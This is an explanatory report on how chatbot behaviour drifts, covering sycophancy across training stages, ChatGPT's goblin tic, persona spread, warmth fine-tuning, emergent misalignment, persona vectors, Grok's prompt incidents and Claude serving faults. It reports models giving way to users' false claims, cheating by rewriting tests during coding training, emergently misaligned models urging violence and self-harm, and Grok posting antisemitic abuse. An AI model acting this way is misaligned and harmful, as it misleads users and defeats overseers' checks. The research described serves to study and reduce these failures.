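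The exception in Gupta and colleagues' study was Qwen2.5, whose base model followed the cues even more often than the released version. Its developers had used earlier chat models to write some of its pre-training data, which may have contributed to this result.

### Yielding across 741 checkpoints

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints, most of them from pre-training. The tests used short moral stories, including one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The main score is how much more often the verdict changed after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

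Most lineages already yielded to disagreement before post-training, which then raised or lowered the score by a median of 11 percentage points. The timing varied:

- In OLMo 3 7B, the score rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the start of *mid-training*, a late phase of pre-training on more carefully selected data. This was when its developers introduced instruction-style examples.
- In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low throughout pre-training, then rose from 10 to 27 points during SFT.
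- In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was already high at the earliest checkpoint the researchers measured.

This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers. One likely reason is that those models had generated their own answers, while Huang and Cai supplied the verdict, which a model may abandon more easily. In Huang and Cai's main test, the user also stated the opposite view, which is stronger pressure than a bare objection.

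The OLMo 3 result also complicates the idea that sycophancy comes from pre-training. A base model may have learned from many instruction-style examples before its developers officially start fine-tuning it, so finding sycophancy in a base model doesn't mean that the model picked it up from ordinary web text.

Models with the same base can also give in to disagreement on different questions. In the peanut story, Hermes 3 had a 12% chance of changing its verdict without disagreement and a 94% chance with it. For Meta's Instruct model, built on the same Llama 3.1 base, disagreement raised the chance only from 49% to 60%.

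In model families that went through supervised fine-tuning, the base model predicted little about which questions the released model would give in on under pressure, while the checkpoint after preference training usually predicted most of the pattern. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai used that checkpoint to identify the 20% of questions most sensitive to pressure, and 90% of their picks were right. When they used another model trained from the same base, only 50% were right. A new round of post-training could therefore change which questions a chatbot gives in on without changing its average sycophancy.

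### An experiment that swapped the preferences

The strongest evidence that preference training matters comes from OLMo 3 7B, one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model gave way 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

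In about half of the pairs in the preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred reply and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected reply. The large model generally writes better answers, but it also gave way to challenges 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained the fine-tuned OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

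The prompts and replies were the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from which replies the training favoured. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 models on pairs written by different combinations of models. The quantity

$$\log \frac{s_{\text{preferred}}}{s_{\text{rejected}}}$$

where each *s* is how often the model that wrote those replies gives way, accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave way.

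The preference pairs did not openly reward agreement. Preferred replies agreed with the user 5.9% of the time and rejected replies 6.4%. When only one reply in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that reply was preferred 10.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the sycophancy, but this did not reduce it. The signal was apparently spread thinly across the data, so a developer who read the examples would probably have found nothing wrong.

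Preference training does not always have this effect. In the official Tülu 3 model, which learned from replies by many models, it slightly reduced how often the model gave in to users. When Blank and colleagues replaced the Tülu 3 data with pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in OLMo 3, whose pushback score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference training. The users in their test proposed a specific wrong answer, which makes models give way more often, leaving less room for an increase. This explains only part of the difference, because the odds of giving way rose by a factor of about 3.5 in Blank and colleagues' test and only 1.15 in Yang and colleagues'. The kinds of question may also matter, since Yang and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo 3 give way more often on maths questions and less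 often on medical ones.

Sycophancy may not have a single origin in training, even within one model. In OLMo 3 7B, the stage with the largest measured rise in sycophancy depended on the type of question: it was mid-training for moral verdicts, supervised fine-tuning for personal advice, preference training for short factual questions, and the final reinforcement learning for opinions.

### Whether this contradicts the approval explanation

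These findings contradict the claim that preference training creates sycophancy from nothing, but they are consistent with the claim that it amplifies sycophancy. In the idealised formula for how training amplifies a bias, a reply that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, so the sycophancy being amplified must have an earlier source.

A trait's origin also doesn't explain why one release has more of it than the last. The versions of GPT-4o before and after the April 2025 update probably shared the same pre-training. If so, pre-training alone can't explain why the later version flattered people so much more. The new reward based on user ratings may explain the increase, but so may the update's fresher data, if it included new fine-tuning examples.

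None of the studies in this section trained a model on feedback from live users. They mostly examined open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on fixed sets of preference pairs, many written or judged by other models. Training on live ratings could affect sycophancy more than training on these fixed sets did, or less if the company also penalises sycophancy. Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which clearly changed its chatbot's behaviour, is a closer guide to the effect of live ratings.

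*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested a different version of the approval explanation, in which a model agrees to please the person it is talking to. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered factual questions that came with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference.

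The paper concludes that factual sycophancy comes largely from giving too much weight to whatever the prompt contains. This is a good argument against the idea that models are seeking approval as they answer. It is a weaker argument against the idea that they learned sycophancy by seeking approval in training, because a habit that raters once rewarded could easily persist after the rewards stop. The models also followed unsupported claims from users more often than the same claims from a neutral third party, so the user still had some special influence. The experiments did not cover praise or emotional validation, which were the main complaints about ChatGPT in April 2025.

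Researchers who blame the earlier stages can fairly say that a company could stop training on users' ratings and still have a sycophantic chatbot. But their argument that preference training is not to blame is weaker than it looks, because other models wrote much of the SFT data, and many of those models had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not trace this influence.

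In the label-swapping experiment, preference training either nearly tripled the rate of giving way or almost eliminated it. The increase came from the developers' choice of which models would write the replies, not from people's liking for agreement. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that developers' decisions about training data may be more to blame for sycophancy than users' preferences are.

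## How a rewarded habit spreads to other settings and later models

Training can change how a chatbot behaves in conversations that the reward never covered. A company can also pass a habit on to later models by training them on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI believes that both happened when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins.

### ChatGPT's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to check those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. ChatGPT mostly used the words in metaphors, and the company did not find the increases especially alarming.

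Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

OpenAI then looked at where the word was appearing. The system prompt for Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. The ratio of mentions per response was therefore

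$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

ChatGPT used "goblin" about 78 times as often with the Nerdy personality as without it. If it had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

The prompt's call for playful language explains some of this. But mentions had also increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

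That percentage measures how widespread the bias was, but OpenAI did not publish the average difference in score, which would show how large it was. Even a small difference can matter under strong optimisation pressure.

### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt. But the mentions it tracked during training rose by nearly the same proportion in responses written without the prompt.

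Even if mentions rise by a similar proportion in Nerdy and other responses, the absolute difference remains large. In an invented example, a doubling might take mentions from 780 to 1,560 per 100,000 Nerdy responses and from 10 to 20 per 100,000 other responses.

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an adjustment that makes creature metaphors more likely in one setting can make them more likely in others. The idealised formula for reinforcement learning does not predict this spread. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt would change only Nerdy responses.

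The goblins inspired one of the tests that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used to study when a habit spreads. They fine-tuned two small open models to show four behaviours: mentioning goblins, sycophancy, reward hacking and unusually short reasoning. For each behaviour they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models in all. They then measured

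$$\text{narrowness} = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \bar{B}_{\text{other prompts}}$$

where *B* is how strongly the model shows the behaviour, such as the percentage of responses that mention goblins. A high value means that the habit mostly stayed where the model learned it.

Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some more unusual prompts hardly spread. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. The larger this distance, the more the habit stayed confined to the prompt it was learned under, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour even when a prompt asks for a different one, so training that changes the default affects every other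 persona.

When the models learned to mention goblins under a prompt called Playful Mentor, the habit mostly stayed under that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. Similarly, in ChatGPT, goblins remained far more common under the Nerdy setting than elsewhere.

Earlier training could make a later habit spread much further. When a model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the average narrowness of goblin training across three prompts fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Goblin training even made later sycophancy training spread more widely, with narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Since companies train chatbots in many stages, a developer can't assume that the effects of a personality reward will stay as contained as they did in an earlier model.

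These models learned to mention goblins by imitating examples, whereas ChatGPT apparently picked up the habit through reinforcement learning. The experiments show that such a habit can spread and what affects how far it spreads, but they don't confirm OpenAI's account of ChatGPT.

### From one model to the next

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
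2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. The company uses some of those responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the word more likely still.

After the fourth step, any model trained on the examples can acquire the habit, even if that model never receives the original reward for being nerdy.

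According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 also talked about goblins because it started training before the company found the cause of the habit. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

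GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

OpenAI's staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. It was too late to change the training data, so they added an instruction not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that outsiders found the instruction in late April, and OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

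### How far the evidence supports OpenAI's account

OpenAI has good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words, but weaker evidence that this reward caused the wider habit. Mentions of creatures rose at the same time with and without the Nerdy prompt, but another change in training could have caused both increases. The company did not report retraining the model without the reward, which would be the most direct test.

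Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but they could have fallen without any change in the model's weights. If Nerdy users had switched to responses that mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have dropped by about two-thirds.

The increase in goblin mentions in GPT-5.5 is better evidence for the feedback loop, because that model had no Nerdy personality to inflate the count. But finding goblins in the fine-tuning data doesn't prove that those examples taught the model to mention them.

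*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how misleading such a search can be. Nautiyal used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small model's habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so the cause was known in advance. Standard methods for tracing a behaviour to its training data did more than four times better than chance. But a method that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by the size of their *gradients*, the signals used to adjust the weights, did about as well.

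Retraining gave much clearer evidence. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained without the responses that had received the extra reward, and the behaviour became 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Leaving out the same number of other responses made no difference. OpenAI compared scores directly instead of using gradients, so its audit avoids this error, but it did not include a retraining test.

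OpenAI also has not explained why the reward favoured creatures. The responses may have been scored as more playful when they used goblin metaphors, but that would not explain why goblins were favoured over the many other metaphors that are equally playful. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, but it gives the Nerdy figures only in connection with GPT-5.4, so the first rise could have had a different cause.

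Some commenters on online forums called the fix superficial, because OpenAI had removed one bad reward without showing that it understood the training process behind it. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because the instruction in Codex suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights. For later models, OpenAI removed the suspected cause, which is a more serious repair. The weak point of that repair is the data filter, which looks for creature words and so can't catch a tic that nobody has noticed.

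Filtering the training data may not remove even a known phrase. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to stop a version of OLMo 3 from telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". The researchers tried many methods of finding the documents responsible, but removing the 10% that each method ranked highest did not make the phrase less common.

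Filtering worked better in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study by the AI interpretability company Goodfire. Preference training had made OLMo 2 comply with some harmful requests that it previously refused. The researchers used a probe to find the examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour. Because results vary, a developer has to retrain and check the result rather than assume that deleting the obvious examples has removed the habit.

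#### Containing a habit during training

A developer could also try to stop a habit from spreading in the first place. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

Training minimises the total, *L*. The first term trains the new behaviour under the training prompt. The second penalises the model when its responses to users' messages, *x*, under the default prompt, *s*₀, differ from those of the original model, *π*₀.

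Without the penalty, training a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread the habit widely to other prompts. In Qwen3 4B, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%.

Zhao and colleagues used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning on coding problems, where the model could cheat by rewriting the test. Cheating fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The cheating disappeared under the training prompt too, so with a personality reward, the same penalty might suppress the style the company wanted along with the goblins.

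### Training for warmth

The goblin habit is mostly harmless, but training a style can also introduce more serious faults. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the results.

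The researchers tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors on all four, with average increases of 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. The gap depended on what else the user's message contained:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
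| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages. But an extra 7.4 points is still substantial, because the original models' error rates were only 4 to 35%, depending on the task.

Fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' higher error rates. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the resulting error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but the average increase in error rate fell only to 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

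Standard tests would have missed most of the damage. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smallest model, which did worse on knowledge.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations from which models learn. People soften bad news for a friend, so a model that learns to sound like a friend may also learn to avoid correcting users. This is plausible, but the rewritten replies deliberately included validating language, so it is less surprising that the warm models validated false beliefs. Training for warmth in a different way might do less harm. The cold models show that the style of the examples matters, but not which part of it is responsible.

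### Narrow training with broad effects

A much more extreme change can occur in *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the model then responded to questions that had nothing to do with code. It advised users to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast and called for humanity to be wiped out.

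The original rates depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. The bad behaviour usually appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding skill, so stopping the training early could prevent it with little loss of that skill.

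Early stopping may work less well when the narrow task is close to the bad behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice using a range of learning schedules. No schedule greatly reduced the general harm without also reducing how well the model learned the advice. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that learning the task was harder to separate from general harm in medical training than in coding.

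Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, though to a lesser degree. Training data can therefore cause some misalignment even when people wrote it and readers rated it highly.

The broadest recent test contradicts the idea that only very large models are vulnerable. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy and deception. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

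$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where *r* is how often the model shows it. If sycophancy rises from 20% to 60%, for example, Δ is 0.5, because the model has gone half of the way from its old rate to 100%.

Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relationship to size. For sycophancy alone, Ministral scored 0.438, while several models scored close to zero. The disagreement with Schreiber and Goldstein may come from the data, since many of the 13 datasets taught behaviour that was more openly bad than writing insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found that models trained on bad medical, finance and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35% of unrelated prompts.

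The two extreme scores in Domingues and colleagues' test may be misleading. Ministral also became less capable, which may explain some of its bad answers. The fine-tuning method left parts of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged, so that model may be less resistant than it looks.

Reversing the effect can be harder than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

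One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model learns about many kinds of character in pre-training, and narrow training strengthens an unpleasant one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that misalignment training in four open models amplified internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Turning up individual features made well-behaved models misbehave in as many as 62% of cases, and turning them down largely restored good behaviour in the misaligned ones, which is good evidence that the features affect behaviour. The web documents most strongly linked to these features included stories about villains and domination, but that link is only a correlation.

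### Persona vectors

If a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, a developer can look for that direction in training data before using it. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 under the name *persona vectors*. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, an automated process starts from a written description of the trait and collects the model's internal activity, *h*, with and without it. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

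$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

The developer scores a training example by measuring how far the model's activity on it, *h*, points along the trait's vector, *v*. The score is *h* · *v* / ‖*v*‖. A high average score for a dataset suggests that training on it may strengthen the trait. Comparing the scores of a model's responses before and after an update can reveal a shift in its character.

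*Concept Influence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this kind of filter on a public collection of assistant conversations. Training on the full collection made a small Qwen model better at following instructions but slightly more harmful. Training on only the 5% of examples that a vector ranked as safest preserved the improvement with a substantially lower "evil" score. *Concept Influence* also reports that training on a full dataset of insecure code gave an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a subset selected for its influence on that trait gave about 10%.

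Language models seem to develop a direction for sycophancy (a pattern in their internal activations) early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted one from OLMo 3 after 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a small fraction of its pre-training. Adding that direction to the later chat model's activations raised its sycophancy score by 16 points.

The method has two weaknesses. A vector may pick up something that merely accompanies the trait, as apparently happened when Yang and colleagues' sycophancy vector gave high scores to cheerful maths problems. A developer also has to know which trait to look for, and OpenAI had little reason to look for goblins before November 2025.

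Developers can also use a persona vector during fine-tuning, a method called *preventative steering*. They add the vector to the model's activity during training, so that training builds less of the trait into the weights, then remove the vector afterwards. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models with data that taught sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, training raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest steering held sycophancy to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models.

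Steering also changed behaviour that it was not meant to change. In Llama, steering against hallucination left the hallucination score at 95% but reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one safety test from 61% to 22%. Steering against sycophancy raised that success rate from 8% to 12%, while results on a second safety test improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

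## Changes in behaviour without retraining

A chatbot can drift even when its weights stay the same, because its replies also depend on the system prompt, the software that runs the model and whatever the service has stored about the user. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt to curb flattery and told Codex not to mention goblins, but changes like these can also cause drift.

### Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network that xAI owns. It replies in public when users tag it, so anyone can see its mistakes.

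On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and it continued to do so for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers.

xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation. The new instruction "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change and admitted that somebody had got around its review process for prompts. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and to publish its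 prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Whoever made the change presumably meant to, but it counts as drift because the company disowned it.

xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the instruction. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* called the explanation "far from precise" about the culprit and the technical details. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

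#### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, Grok was posting antisemitic abuse and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. The account it tagged was apparently unrelated to her, and the video the screenshot came from seems to have been online since 2021.

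xAI's explanation was that an update to related code, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had accidentally put a set of old instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI then froze Grok's public account, though people could still chat with it privately.

To find the cause, xAI ran tests in which it removed parts of the instructions. Willison (2025) reproduced its statement, which blamed three of them:

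- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

The second and third instructions look fairly harmless, but matching the tone of an abusive thread meant writing more abuse. xAI said the instruction about tone had led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, however unsavoury, when it should have refused.

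xAI's usual tests probably had little chance of catching the problem with the July update. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions* (2025), xAI said that it tests each new model before connecting it to the bot, but this update changed the instructions around the model. xAI then deleted the old code, rebuilt the system that had used it and published the new prompt.

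Outsiders had several reasons to doubt that xAI's account was complete. Willison could not find the line about offending people in the history of Grok's published prompts. The line may have been older than that history, which would fit xAI's account, but its absence still means that the published prompts did not include all the instructions Grok was using.

xAI had also deliberately changed the published prompt over the 4 July weekend. As Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported, the new version told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This line was not among the three that xAI blamed. If the abuse started only after the code update on 7 July, the old instructions are the better suspects, but the new line pushed in the same direction and may have made them more harmful.

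xAI blamed Grok's instructions rather than the underlying model. But on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Both explanations can be right, because the instructions can account for the sudden change and the training for what Grok wrote after receiving them.

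#### Later incidents

The July posts soon caused another problem. When people asked Grok 4, a new model, for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) reports that xAI responded by adjusting the prompts again.

At least two more incidents occurred in 2026. In March, X investigated racist and hateful posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). It is impossible to tell whether this was drift without trying the same prompts on an earlier version. In August, Grok sent users gibberish, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that xAI called this a temporary bug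 and fixed it.

### Faults in the software that runs Claude

Faults in serving software can be much harder to find than faults in a system prompt, which is written in ordinary language. Anthropic learned this in August and September 2025, when three software faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains each one.

The first was a routing error that sent some ordinary requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong kind of server, their later messages were likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

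The share of affected requests also varied by platform. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On Amazon's cloud platform, which offers the same model, the share never rose above 0.18%.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A person who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious errors.

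The third affected the step in which the software picks each token at random from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these tokens. A bug in the *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results.

A model completing a sentence about the capital of France might give "Paris" a probability of 97%, "Lyon" 2% and "Nice" 1%. If the software mistakenly drops "Paris", it will choose "Lyon" two-thirds of the time and "Nice" the rest, even though the model's weights still favour "Paris".

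Anthropic added a workaround for a problem in December 2024. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause, but the removal exposed a deeper, related bug.

#### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained about Claude Code for about six weeks in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three separate causes, none of them in the model's weights.

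In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *effort*, the setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but most people kept the new default, and many found Claude Code less intelligent. The change was deliberate, but it counts as drift because the company later called it "the wrong tradeoff".

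Later that month, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself.

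In April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy. The line limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt to see what each did, one evaluation showed that this line had lowered performance by 3% for both the new model and the previous one.

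#### How long each fault lasted and why tests missed it

| Fault | How long it lasted | Share affected | Why tests missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025, and longer on some platforms | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Staff did not connect a jump in complaints with a routine change to how they spread requests across servers |
| Nonsensical tokens | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not published | Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters only afterwards |
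| Faulty token selection | 25 August to 4 September 2025 for Claude Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published | The bug came and went, depending on details such as whether debugging tools were on |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Not published | Tests did find slightly lower intelligence, but Anthropic thought the extra speed was worth it |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Not published | It happened only after an idle hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
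| Word limits | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not published | Several weeks of testing used too narrow a set of evaluations |

Benchmark scores hardly showed the damage from the 2025 faults, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted which conversations its engineers could read. Because the faults overlapped and affected different people, users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month.

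Persistent complaints from many users deserve more weight than one disappointing answer. In both episodes, users were right that something had got worse. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints in the second episode were "grounded in real problems".

Many users suspect companies of quietly weakening their models to save money. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Its two accounts don't contradict this, but outsiders cannot check it. The change in default effort does show that a company can knowingly give up some quality for other reasons, such as speed.

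### Memory and personalisation

A company can also cause drift by giving a chatbot information about the user, for example by switching on a memory feature or changing what it stores. In May 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that memory generally made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Later studies of other memory systems suggest that memory often does increase sycophancy, although the size of the effect varies enormously.

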